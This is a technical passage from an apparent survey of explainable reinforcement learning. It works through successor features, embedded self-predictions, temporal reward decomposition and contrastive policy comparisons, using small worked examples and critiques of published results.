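This method generalizes the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it as a table with a row for every starting state $s$ and a column for every future state $x$:

$$M^{\pi}(s,x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}=x]\,\middle|\,s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

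Each entry is a discounted occupancy, with the policy choosing the first action as well as the later ones. The table satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates a long-run total to the next step and the long-run total from there:

$$M^{\pi}(s,x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}[s'=x]+\gamma\,M^{\pi}(s',x)\right]$$

Values satisfy an equation of the same form, with a reward in place of the visit to $x$, so an agent can learn the table of expected visits with the same kind of update it uses to learn values. Belief maps are a version of this table, and Yau and colleagues point out that their updates guarantee that the maps agree with the Q-values.

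The successor representation was originally meant to help an agent adapt when the rewards change but the environment does not. Carvalho and colleagues note that it describes only one policy, needs a finite list of states and goes out of date when the environment's dynamics change. It can differ greatly between policies. In their small grid example, with the same starting square, the occupancy of one square is 0.16 for an agent that moves at random and 0.66 for an agent that heads straight for a goal.

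Successor features remove the need for a list of states. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expected reward for each step is a weighted sum of features. If $\phi(s,a,s')$ is the list of feature values for a step and $w$ is the list of weights, the reward is $\phi(s,a,s')\cdot w$. The successor features are the expected discounted sums of the features:

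$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\middle|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\right]$$

They have their own Bellman equation, with the features in place of the reward:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum over time, which leaves

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

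Three features are enough for the delivery robot: arriving at Depot, arriving in Ditch, and driving a stretch of road or bridge. We can compute the road's successor features backwards, starting from the last move. The move from R2 to Depot gives (1, 0, 0). The move from R1 to R2 gives (0, 0, 1) + 0.9 × (1, 0, 0) = (0.9, 0, 1), and the move from S to R1 gives (0, 0, 1) + 0.9 × (0.9, 0, 1) = (0.81, 0, 1.9).

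| Feature | Weight | Successor feature, road | Successor feature, bridge | Weight × feature, road | Weight × feature, bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| Damage | −20 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Fuel | −1 | 1.9 | 1 | −1.9 | −1 |

The last two columns are the component Q-values from reward decomposition, so reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward components and every weight is 1. If instead each state has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent arrives there and 0 otherwise, the successor features are the occupancies.

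Keeping the weights separate lets a reader calculate how much they would have to change before the robot chose differently. If the fuel penalty for each stretch were $f$, the road would be worth 8.1 − 1.9$f$ and the bridge 3.6 − $f$, so the robot should prefer the road as long as $f$ is below 5. This threshold is exact here because the robot has only one decision to make.

Features with a weight of 0 can also be useful. If R2 were the street outside a school, its feature would be 0.9 for the road and 0 for the bridge, but a reward decomposition would have no bar for it. An explanation may therefore need more features than there are rewarded transitions. Barreto and colleagues see no point in having more, which is sensible if the aim is to compute values.

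### Features built for transfer

Barreto and colleagues wanted agents to reuse what they learned in one task when doing another, which researchers call transfer. Their tasks share an environment and differ only in the weights, just as an animal values food and water differently depending on how hungry or thirsty it is. An agent that has learned policies for several old tasks, with the successor features of each, can value each old policy under the new weights with one multiplication. It then takes the action with the highest value under any of the old policies. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, this does at least as well as the best old policy.

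They tested the method in a four-room world where the agent collected three kinds of object on its way to a goal. The objects' rewards changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks. The agents with successor features earned on average more than twice as much reward as another method that also reused old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

This way of choosing actions makes the successor features less reliable as explanations. Suppose the agent turns left because an old policy's features look best after a left turn. At the next step, a different old policy may look better, and the agent will switch to it. The features behind the first choice then describe what would have happened had the agent kept following the first policy. By the theorem, the agent's true total reward is at least as high as the total those features imply, so this method, unlike HRA, does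 not overestimate the reward the agent can collect. But the theorem does not bound any single feature, so the agent may end up with more deliveries and more damage than the features showed.

### What makes a feature readable

A successor feature is only as understandable as the feature it adds up, and the features that work best for learning may be hard to interpret. In the four-room experiment, some agents received features that predicted the rewards perfectly, while others learned their own features from the first 20 tasks. The agents with learned features seemed to reach good performance sooner. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this is because learned features are active almost everywhere, which gives the agent a constant signal to learn from. But a feature that is active almost everywhere does not correspond to any particular event.

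Predicting the reward correctly does not make learned features meaningful either, because any set of features can be mixed into another set that gives the same values. For example, the robot could replace "delivery" and "damage" with their sum and their difference:

| Feature | Weight | Road | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery plus damage | −5 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Delivery minus damage | 15 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

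With fuel added, the Q-values are still 6.2 and 2.6. The first feature is really "the run has finished", and its weight wrongly suggests that the robot loses 5 points for finishing.

Learned features can also fail completely. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* that if an agent learns features and successor features together from images, using only the Bellman equation above, it can satisfy the equation while ignoring the images. With γ at 0.9, a network that gives every feature the value 1 and every successor feature the value 10 satisfies the equation exactly, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. They avoid this by training the network to get the Q-values right and fitting the weights separately to predict each reward.

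To test whether the resulting successor features still contained information about where the agent would go, Chua and colleagues trained a second network to convert them into the successor representation of a small maze. The conversion worked well, both when the agent saw the whole maze and when it saw only its own surroundings, so the features did contain this information. But extracting it required training the second network on the true occupancies, which nobody has in a large problem.

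Chua and colleagues dismiss hand-made features because they do not scale to real-world applications. Lin, Lam and Fern, whose method is described next, argue that features often exist already or are reasonably easy to get from experts, and that many applications would gain enough from good explanations to justify the effort. Chua and colleagues have a different aim, which is to build agents that keep learning as their environment changes. Anyone who wants to read the predictions has to name the features at some point, and naming them before training seems easier than working out afterwards what a network has learned.

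### Building the predictions into the agent

Successor features are one kind of general value function, which predicts the discounted sum of any chosen signal, such as energy use, time spent in a region or change in altitude. A designer could train several general value functions alongside an ordinary agent and show users their predictions. But the agent might not use these predictions to choose actions, so a difference between the predictions for two actions might not be why it chose one over the other.

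Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, solve this by making the predictions the agent's only route to a Q-value. Their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model has two networks. One takes the state and action and predicts the discounted sums $Q_F(s,a)$ of a list of named features $F$. The other, the combining network $C$, sees only these predictions and turns them into a Q-value:

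$$Q(s,a)=C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

The predictions describe the future under the policy that follows from these same Q-values, which is why they are self-predictions. After a step with reward $r$ and features $F$, the two networks learn from the targets

$$Q_F(s,a)\rightarrow F+\gamma\,Q'_F(s',a^{+})\qquad\qquad C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big)\rightarrow r+\beta\,Q'(s',a^{+})$$

where $a^{+}$ is the action with the highest Q-value in $s'$, β is the discount factor for rewards and the primes mark older copies of the networks, as in DQN. The reward's error adjusts only the combining network. If it also adjusted the prediction network, the prediction labelled "fuel" could drift towards whatever number was most useful for estimating reward.

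Reward decomposition is the case where the features are reward components and $C$ adds them up. A general $C$ also helps when an agent receives a reward only for winning a game. The reward then has no components to separate, but an ESP agent can still predict damage to each side's bases and learn how that damage affects its chance of winning.

Lin, Lam and Fern prove that in a table-based version, the policy converges to the optimal one and the predictions come as close as desired to their true values, if the older copies stay fixed for long enough between updates. The features also have to be rich enough that situations with different values never give the combining function the same input. If the robot's only feature were fuel, a safe bridge and an icy one of the same length would have to get the same value. Like the drQ theorem, the proof assumes that the optimal policy is unique.

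### Dividing up the credit

When $C$ is a weighted sum, each feature's contribution to a preference is its weight times the difference between the two actions' predictions for that feature. When $C$ is a neural network, a feature has no single weight because its effect depends on the values of the others. Lin, Lam and Fern therefore use integrated gradients. They move in a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the preferred action's, average the slope of $C$ with respect to each feature along the way, and use that average as the feature's weight.

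Suppose $C$ multiplies two features, and the predictions are (1, 1) for the rejected action and (3, 2) for the preferred action. The Q-values are 1 and 6, so the features' contributions must add up to 5. The slope for the first feature is the value of the second, which averages 1.5 along the straight line between the two predictions, so the first feature contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3. The slope for the second feature averages 2, so it contributes 2 × 1 = 2. Using slopes only at the preferred action would give a total of 4 + 3 = 7, and using them only at the rejected action would give 2 + 1 = 3.

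Lin, Lam and Fern call an explanation sound if the contributions add up to the difference in Q-values. This is a useful check, but many explanations pass it, including one that gives all the credit to any single feature on which the two actions differ. Integrated gradients are a reasonable way to choose among them, but the straight line between the two actions' predictions may go through combinations that no real future would produce and on which the network was not trained.

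The contributions then go through the positive half of the MSX, which keeps the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages.

### Lunar Lander, CartPole and Tug of War

Lin, Lam and Fern tested ESP agents in Lunar Lander, in CartPole and in Tug of War, a game they built on StarCraft II. In Tug of War, two players buy buildings that send soldiers down two lanes in 30-second waves. A player wins by destroying either enemy base, and if all the bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses. The agent may have thousands of purchases to choose from and receives a reward of 1 for a win and nothing otherwise. One version of the agent had 131 features and another had 17. The 17 were the damage to each of the four bases by each of three kinds of soldier, which base ends up weakest, and whether the game lasts 40 waves.

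Over ten training runs per agent, ESP agents did as well as ordinary DQN agents in Lunar Lander and CartPole. In Tug of War, the 17-feature agent consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100% and learned more steadily than the others. A control agent with the same two-part network, trained only on the reward, never learned the game when it had to pass its information through 17 unnamed numbers. By the end of training, the predicted feature totals were close to the true totals, which the researchers measured by simulation, in all three domains.

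In their CartPole example, the agent pushes left when the cart is near the right end of the track, and the main reason in the explanation is the cart's position. The researchers then reversed the sign of every number in the state, which puts the cart near the left end. The physics is symmetrical, so the agent should now push right. Instead, it pushes left again, towards the end of the track, and the MSX contains only a feature for the pole's angle. The researchers conclude that the agent has not learned how dangerous the left edge is, presumably because it was rarely there in training.

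In one Tug of War game, the agent faced an opponent it had not trained against. A large force was attacking its bottom base, and it had 1,500 minerals, enough to defend. It bought a single building and lost. The explanation compared this choice with buying more defenders, and showed that the agent preferred the building mainly because of the damage it expected to inflict in the top lane later. The agent did expect more defenders to help protect the base, but gave this too little weight. The researchers found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training.

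Both cases show an advantage over a reward decomposition, which would have only one bar in each, for surviving in CartPole and for winning in Tug of War. The diagnoses are plausible but less certain than the observed mistakes. Training the agent on the missing situations and checking whether the mistake disappears would be a stronger test. The explanations also seem less informative when two actions are nearly equal. In one Lunar Lander state, the agent slightly preferred its main engine to its right engine because of distance and the landing of one leg, which the researchers call "more arbitrary".

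### Putting time back

Like any discounted sum, an ESP agent's prediction for "delivery" mixes how likely a delivery is with how soon it comes. The cure is to leave out the sum over time and report the forecast for each step:

| Step | Expected reward, road | Expected reward, bridge | Chance of Depot by bridge | Chance of Ditch by bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
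| 3 | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discounted expected rewards again add up to 6.2 and 2.6. The discounted chances in each of the last two columns add up to the bridge's occupancies, 0.72 and 0.18. The table of each state's probability at each step is therefore the most detailed, and the occupancies, component values and Q-values are all sums over it. The step-by-step rewards show the timing, which the sums lose, but the average of +4 still does not reveal the ditch.

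*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, by Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, presents a method that estimates the expected value of an outcome at each future step. The designer chooses the outcome, which can be a reward, a reward component or an event. For an event, the expected value is the probability that it happens at that step. If the events cover every possibility and each has a fixed reward, the expected rewards can also be calculated from these probabilities.

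The method learns the total outcome over the next $h$ steps, for every $h$ up to some horizon. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the estimate for $h$ steps, with $Q_0$ equal to 0. After a step with outcome $o$, the update is

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow Q_h(s,a)+\alpha\left[o+\gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a')-Q_h(s,a)\right]$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy under explanation would take in $s'$. Subtracting neighbouring totals and undoing the discount gives the outcome at a single step. For the road, the totals are −1, −1.9 and 6.2. The differences are −1, −0.9 and 8.1, and dividing them by 1, 0.9 and 0.81 gives −1, −1 and 10.

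Ruggeri and colleagues prove that these estimates converge when they are stored in a table. The proof is simpler than the one for drQ because each estimate depends only on the estimate for a shorter horizon. The one-step estimate converges because it is an average of observed outcomes. The two-step estimate then converges, and so on for longer horizons. The policy is also fixed before the explanations are learned, so ties between actions cannot prevent convergence.

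A finite horizon omits everything that happens after it. In their experiment, γ is 0.99 and the horizon is 30 steps, so the omitted part could be as large as 74 for an outcome whose discounted total cannot exceed 100. The forecast is still useful in practice because most of what matters in their test problem happens within 30 steps.

### A taxi that can run out of fuel

The test problem is the Taxi game with fuel and traffic added. Each move uses one unit of fuel, refuelling adds two, and traffic blocks one move in ten. The taxi earns 10 for picking up the passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. Ruggeri and colleagues trained the taxi with Q-learning, then trained a separate predictor for each of six events, including pickup, refuelling and failure. They trained each predictor on 5 million steps of experience, ten times as many as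 they used to train the taxi.

Two of the examples start from states that differ only in the fuel level. With 10 units, the taxi will probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel between steps 4 and 12 and pick up the passenger from about step 18. This shows that the policy has learned a threshold between 9 and 10 units. The taxi may still refuel with 10 units, because it goes to the petrol station if it meets traffic early on. The table gives a separate probability for each event, so readers have to work out for themselves that the refuelling and the early delivery happen in different runs.

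In another example, the taxi prefers moving south to moving east, although moving south leaves it with about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. South is better because the forecast for moving east shows a comparable risk of running out, along with a later delivery and extra costs for driving and refuelling. The risk comes from the situation the taxi is already in.

Because the problem is small, Ruggeri and colleagues could compute the true probabilities and compare them with the predictions. They conclude that the predictions are accurate for all actions. Their mean squared errors support this, as they correspond to typical errors of 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. However, these averages probably include many steps at which the event almost never happens, so a prediction near 0 is easy. The largest errors were much bigger. Depending on the event, they ranged from 12 to 28 percentage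 points for actions the taxi chose and from 21 to 78 points for actions it rejected. A contrastive explanation always involves a rejected action, so a few of these explanations could be badly wrong. The researchers add that the errors are mostly underestimates, because the tables start at zero.

### Temporal Reward Decomposition in Atari games

Ruggeri and colleagues learn totals because, they argue, an agent cannot learn the outcome at a single step directly from another policy's data. This seems too strong, because the outcome expected $h$ steps from now is the average of the outcome expected $h-1$ steps from the next state, and an agent can learn that from the same single steps of experience. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) had already used this relation for rewards in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*.

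Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), changes the agent's own Q-network. Instead of one number per action, the network outputs a list: the discounted expected reward at each of the next $N$ steps, and one final entry for everything after that. The agent adds up the list to get the Q-value and acts on the sum. After a step with reward $r$, the targets for the entries are

$$q_0\rightarrow r\qquad q_i\rightarrow\gamma\,q_{i-1}(s',a^{+})\qquad q_N\rightarrow\gamma\left[q_{N-1}(s',a^{+})+q_N(s',a^{+})\right]$$

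where $i$ runs from 1 to $N-1$ and $a^{+}$ is the action with the highest sum in $s'$. In words, the next state's list moves along by one place, the reward just received fills the first place, and the last two entries merge. Training the network only to get the sum right did not produce correct lists, as one would expect, since many lists have the same sum.

In their introductory example, a drone with a discount factor of 0.95 can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, at steps 2 to 5, or up to a chest worth 4 points at step 5. The Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. The expected discounted rewards at steps 1 to 5 are (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down and (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up. These show that the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner. A reward decomposition would show that down leads to coins and up leads to a chest, but not when the drone reaches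 them.

Towers and colleagues applied the method to agents that could already play Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They trained a new network to imitate each original, first on 1 million recorded steps and then on 4 million steps of play. With 25 future steps in the list, the new agents scored 399, 1,444 and 2,756 in the three games, against 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. These scores come from a single training run, so they are better evidence that the change does little harm than that it helps. The new agents ran about 10% slower. The explanations describe the new agents, which learned to play much like the originals.

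The researchers used 40 future steps for the explanations. In Space Invaders, the agent's reward forecast peaks every 8 or 9 steps, which matches how often it can shoot. The peaks at steps 6 and 15 are sharp, while later ones spread over several steps as the timing becomes less certain. Because training clips rewards so that each hit counts as 1, the expected reward at a step can also be read as the agent's estimate of its chance of scoring then.

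Towers and colleagues checked that the new agents' Q-values were close to those of the original agents. As with a belief map, the total can be right even when the entries are wrong, so a better test would be to compare the lists with the rewards the agents receive during play.

The lists also allow a saliency map for each future reward. In Breakout, the map for the next step's reward highlights the ball, and the map for the reward 40 steps away gives more weight to the bricks. These maps are easier to interpret than an ordinary saliency map because each one links the highlighted pixels to a particular prediction.

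Long games need long lists, which make the network's output larger. Towers and colleagues therefore also let each entry cover several steps, which extends the prediction further ahead but makes the timing less precise. In the printed loss for this version, the sum for the first group of rewards leaves out discounting and includes one reward too many. This does not match the paper's own definition of the entry, so the formula is worth checking before reproducing the method.

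Their last example comes from Seaquest, a submarine game. They subtract the forecast for waiting from the forecast for firing. The difference has one spike in favour of firing, soon followed by a spike of about the same size in favour of waiting, and then stays near zero. The agent that waits will probably fire a moment later and collect the same reward, because it returns to its usual policy after the first action.

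## Contrasting two policies by where they go

A foil that changes only one action, such as waiting in Seaquest, often makes little difference to what the agent does. Explaining to a passenger why the taxi did not take the motorway requires a foil that is a second policy.

Two policies can disagree in thousands of states, so an explanation has to select a few of them. In a dissertation supervised by Michael Littman at Brown University, Lee selects the one state where switching from the agent's policy to the other would reduce expected reward the most. Lee finds this state by splitting the agent's expected visits into those before and those after it reaches a given state.

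Lee calculates these visits from the environment's transition probabilities. An earlier part of the dissertation suggests that relying on the agent's own estimates to answer "what if" questions would probably give wrong answers. Lee and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player fills in the lines of a maze while avoiding enemies. When they made small changes to the board, such as filling in a few lines beforehand or starting the player in a different place, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without completing a line. It also overestimated its future reward in the unfamiliar states.

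### Splitting a run at one state

Let $s_0$ be the starting state, $s^*$ the state under examination and $\tau$ the step at which the agent first reaches $s^*$. If the agent never gets there, $\tau$ is infinite. Lee divides the discounted occupancy of every state $x$ into two parts:

$$M_{\text{before}}(x)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_{t+1}=x,\ t<\tau)\qquad M_{\text{after}}(x)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_{t+1}=x,\ t\ge\tau)$$

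The first arrival at $s^*$ counts as "before". Every arrival belongs to exactly one part, so the two parts add up to the full occupancy, and multiplying each by the rewards splits the value in the same way. If the delivery robot takes the road and $s^*$ is R1, the arrival at R1 belongs to the "before" part and contributes −1. The later arrivals at R2 and Depot contribute −0.9 + 8.1 = 7.2, which brings the road's total value to 6.2.

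Both parts follow recurrences like Khan's for the full occupancy. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that the agent follows until it reaches $s^*$, and $\pi_1$ the policy that it follows from then on. Then

$$M_{\text{before}}(x)=\sum_{s\neq s^*}\Pr(x\mid s,\pi_0)\left[\mathbb{1}[s=s_0]+\gamma\,M_{\text{before}}(s)\right]$$

$$M_{\text{after}}(x)=w\,\Pr(x\mid s^*,\pi_1)+\gamma\sum_{s}\Pr(x\mid s,\pi_1)\,M_{\text{after}}(s)$$

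where

$$w=\mathbb{1}[s^*=s_0]+\gamma\,M_{\text{before}}(s^*)$$

The first sum leaves out $s^*$ because everything after a visit to $s^*$ belongs to the second part. If $\pi_1$ is the same as $\pi_0$, the second table describes what the agent will do; otherwise, it describes what would happen if the agent switched to $\pi_1$ on reaching $s^*$.

Lee proves that a program can solve recurrences of this kind by starting with a table of zeros and applying the formula repeatedly. The formulas are a better basis for an implementation than the dissertation's pseudocode, which omits the γ in $w$ and resets each table to zero on every pass, so it would never converge.

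### The impact of a switch

Lee calls the cost of switching from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ at $s^*$, measured from the start of the run, the impact of the switch:

$$I(s^*)=\sum_x R(x)\left[M^{\pi_0}_{\text{after}}(x)-M^{\pi_1}_{\text{after}}(x)\right]$$

The rewards earned before $s^*$ cancel, because the agent behaves the same way until then. To find the most important state, the algorithm takes each state in turn as $s^*$. It computes $M_{\text{before}}$ under $\pi_0$, then $M_{\text{after}}$ once for each policy, and multiplies the difference by the rewards. It returns the state with the largest impact.

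The recurrences also imply a shorter formula. $M_{\text{before}}(s^*)$ counts only the first arrival at $s^*$, with a weight of $\gamma^{\tau-1}$, so $w$ is the expected value of $\gamma^{\tau}$. In other words, $w$ is the discounted probability of reaching $s^*$: the chance of getting there, with a factor of γ for every step on the way. Now consider an agent that starts at $s^*$ and follows $\pi_1$. Its ordinary discounted occupancies satisfy

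$$M^{\pi_1}(s^*,x)=\Pr(x\mid s^*,\pi_1)+\gamma\sum_s \Pr(x\mid s,\pi_1)\,M^{\pi_1}(s^*,s)$$

Multiplying both sides by $w$ gives exactly the recurrence for $M_{\text{after}}$, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. Therefore $M_{\text{after}}(x)=w\,M^{\pi_1}(s^*,x)$. Multiplying by the rewards and adding up gives $w\,V^{\pi_1}(s^*)$, where $V^{\pi_1}(s^*)$ is the expected discounted reward from $s^*$ onwards under $\pi_1$. The same holds for $\pi_0$, so

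$$I(s^*)=w\left[V^{\pi_0}(s^*)-V^{\pi_1}(s^*)\right]$$

The impact is the discounted probability $w$ of reaching the state times the gap between the two policies' values there. For the delivery robot at the loading bay, $w$ is 1, and switching from the road to the bridge has an impact of 6.2 − 2.6 = 3.6. If the robot reaches another state only one time in a hundred, two steps into its run, and its own policy's value there is 50 higher than the alternative's, switching there has an impact of 0.01 × 0.81 × 50 = 0.405.

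Lee compares the impact with two simpler measures that would, or at least could, lead to the opposite choice here. The value gap is the difference between $V^{\pi_0}(s)$ and $V^{\pi_1}(s)$, which is 50 in the rare state. The Q-value gap is the value lost by taking $\pi_1$'s action for one step and then returning to $\pi_0$. Neither measure accounts for whether the agent ever reaches the state.

Lee describes the impact as taking only slightly more computation than the simpler measures. This seems optimistic, since the algorithm needs three tables of occupancies for every candidate state. With the shorter formula, a program needs each policy's values once, one "before" table per candidate, and the "after" tables only for the state it selects.

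One weakness of the search is that it looks for the state with the largest positive impact, where the switch would hurt the most. That is sensible if $\pi_0$ is optimal, but if the agent is flawed, the most useful state to report may be one where the other policy would do much better.

It also doesn't necessarily find a state where the policies choose different actions. If the robot starts at the gate, one step before the bay, switching at the gate has an impact of 3.24, the same as switching at the bay (0.9 × 3.6). Both policies take the same action at the gate, so an explanation that pointed to the gate would puzzle the user. Searching only the states where the policies' actions differ would avoid this.

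### GridWorld

Lee tried the method on a grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, (0,0). A run ends with a reward of +1 at the goal in the top right corner, (3,2), or −1 in the lava just below it, (3,1). There is a wall at (1,1). Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1.

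The agent's policy, which Lee computed as the optimal one, goes up the left side and along the top. If the agent ends up beside the lava, at (2,1), it pushes against the wall until a slip carries it up or down, so it can never fall in. The foil is a policy that takes the shortest path to the goal from every square, even past the lava. The three measures give these results, according to the dissertation's heat maps:

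| Measure | Square with the highest score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value gap | (2,1) | 0.066 |
| Value gap | (1,0) | 0.191 |
| Impact | (1,0) | 0.029 |

The dissertation's text instead reports that both simpler measures select (2,1) and only the impact selects (1,0). It gives the largest value gap as 0.081, the heat map's figure for (2,1), but the map shows 0.191 at (1,0). The text also swaps the descriptions of the two simpler measures.

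The heat maps are more likely to be right because they agree with the formula for impact. The occupancies fit a discount factor of about 0.99, and $M_{\text{before}}$ at (1,0) is 0.155, so $w$ is about 0.153. Multiplying $w$ by 0.191 gives 0.029, the reported impact. The experiment therefore shows a difference between the impact and the Q-value gap, but not between the impact and the value gap.

The "after" occupancies for (1,0) explain the result better than the number 0.029:

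| Where the agent goes after (1,0) | Keeps the optimal policy | Switches to the shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.142 | 0.127 |
| Lava | 0 | 0.020 |
| All other squares | 1.160 | 0.612 |

An agent that switches spends about half as long on the grid, but it risks the lava. These figures account for the small chance of reaching (1,0). For an agent already there, the lava's occupancy is 0.020 / 0.153, or about 0.13. With the dissertation's stated penalty of 0.04 per step, the table's figures would give an impact of about 0.013, which differs from the reported one. A penalty of 0.01 gives almost exactly the reported impact, so Lee probably used that.

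The starting square has an impact of 0 in the heat map, which is what the formula gives without the first term of $w$. With that term, the impact at the start is the whole value gap there, 0.029. The start and (1,0) then have equal impacts to three decimal places, although both policies go up from the start. This is nearly the same tie as the robot's at the gate.

The value gap at (1,0) comes from choices at several squares, and the performance difference lemma shows how much each contributes. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) sets out a general version of it. In its simplest form,

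$$V^{\pi_0}(s)-V^{\pi_1}(s)=\sum_x d(x)\left[V^{\pi_0}(x)-Q^{\pi_0}(x,\pi_1(x))\right]$$

where $d(x)$ is the expected number of discounted visits to $x$ by an agent that starts at $s$ and follows $\pi_1$, counting the present state. The term in brackets is the Q-value gap. Applying the lemma to Lee's figures for (1,0) gives:

| Square | Visits after switching | Q-value gap | Share of the value gap |
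|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1.39 | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| (2,0) | 1.21 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| (3,0) | 0.14 | 0.049 | 0.007 |
| (2,1) | 1.17 | 0.066 | 0.077 |

The shares add up to 0.192, which matches the heat map's 0.191 apart from rounding. The largest share comes from (2,1), the square with the largest Q-value gap, so the measures do not really conflict. Switching at (1,0) loses the most value, mainly because of what the new policy does later, beside the lava. An explanation could give the user both facts.

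### Blackjack

In the Blackjack experiment, the foil is the dealer's rule of drawing cards until the total reaches 17. Lee reports only the impact for this game, so the experiment doesn't compare impact with the simpler measures. In the text, the state with the highest impact is a player's 16 against a dealer's 10, but in the diagram and the generated explanation it is 16 against 5.

The outcomes in the diagram fit a dealer showing a 5. The optimal policy sticks on 16 and wins 42% of the time because the dealer goes bust. A dealer showing a 10 goes bust only about half as often. Under the dealer's rule, the player draws a card and goes bust 62% of the time, winning only 25% of the time. A card player would probably find these percentages a good explanation on their own.

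The generated explanation gives the impact as 0.029, the same figure as in GridWorld, which is probably a copying error. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the value gap at this state is about 0.29. The dealer starts with a 5 in only one hand out of 13, so the impact is at most about 0.022, and it must be lower still because the player also has to reach 16.

Lee acknowledges that the method works only for a finite number of states, and suggests grouping or sampling states to extend it. The exact calculation also needs the transition probabilities, and someone has to provide the second policy.

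### Foils from a question and foils from the agent

van der Waa and colleagues build the second policy from the user's question. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster, and the user asks why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. Their program adds a table of bonuses, $Q_I$, to the agent's learned Q-values, $Q_t$:

$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

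The foil policy acts on $Q_f$, whose bonuses favour the actions the user suggested and fade along a bell curve as the simulated agent moves away from the current state. The curve's width, σ, sets how long the foil lasts, and the agent returns to its usual policy after a distance of about 3σ. The researchers used bonuses rather than the simpler method of forcing the agent to do exactly what the user said, because they wanted the foil to stay close to how the agent chooses actions.

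The printed formula for the bonuses does not seem to achieve this. It multiplies the difference between the immediate rewards of the suggested action and the usual one by positive factors. At the loading bay, the road and the bridge both earn −1 on the next step, so the bridge would get no bonus and the foil robot would still take the road. The bonus would have to exceed the Q-value gap of 3.6 to make the robot cross the bridge.

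Trained classifiers then translate the simulated states into concepts a person would recognise, such as "next to a trap". The explanation lists either all the situations and outcomes expected under the agent's policy or only those that the foil would not lead to.

In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for the grid. They preferred explanations that were informative and covered the whole policy. The researchers point out that the best next move was usually obvious in this grid, so an explanation of a single action may have seemed trivial. The survey measured which explanations people liked, not whether the explanations helped them predict what the agent would do.

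Another option is to take the foils from the agent itself. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, start with a collection of recorded runs and choose one to explain. They then go back to each state along the run, make the agent take a different action there, and let it continue with its usual policy. If all the alternatives turn out worse, the user has reason to believe that the agent's path was good.

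To choose the run, they score each step by the gap between the best and worst Q-values, multiplied by a measure of closeness to the goal, and average the scores over the run. They tested this on runs collected throughout training, so both good and bad runs were included. In Lunar Lander, the five top-ranked runs had an average reward of 207, compared with 117 when they used only the Q-value gap. In Acrobot, where a jointed arm has to swing its tip up to a certain height, the difference was about one step in 70.

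The alternatives to their chosen run were all longer in Acrobot and all earned less in Lunar Lander, whereas some alternatives to the run chosen by the Q-value gap alone were better than that run. But their procedure picks the best-performing of the top-ranked runs, so the chosen run was already likely to beat the alternatives.

The measure of closeness also looks doubtful in Acrobot. It divides the size of the current state's value by the size of the final state's value. The arm loses a point for every step, so states far from the goal have the most negative values, and the measure is highest there.

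These foils have the same weakness as the one in Seaquest, because the agent returns to its usual policy after one forced action. Clifford and colleagues add that the method is less informative for a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all of the same quality. They suggest finding a few critical states within a run and creating alternatives only from those. Lee's impact would be one way to choose these states.

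### Two agents that both do the job

Sometimes a user has to choose between two competent agents, such as a cautious driver and a fast one. Neither policy is then a mistake, and the loss in reward that Lee measures depends on whose reward function we use. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to separate differences in preference from differences in ability.

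The method runs one agent until the other would choose a different action. From that state, it follows both agents separately for 10 steps and records where each one ends up. It counts the disagreement as a matter of preference if both agents are confident in their choices, they value that state about equally, and each rates its own outcome about as highly as the other rates its own. A statistical test then finds the features on which the outcomes differ.

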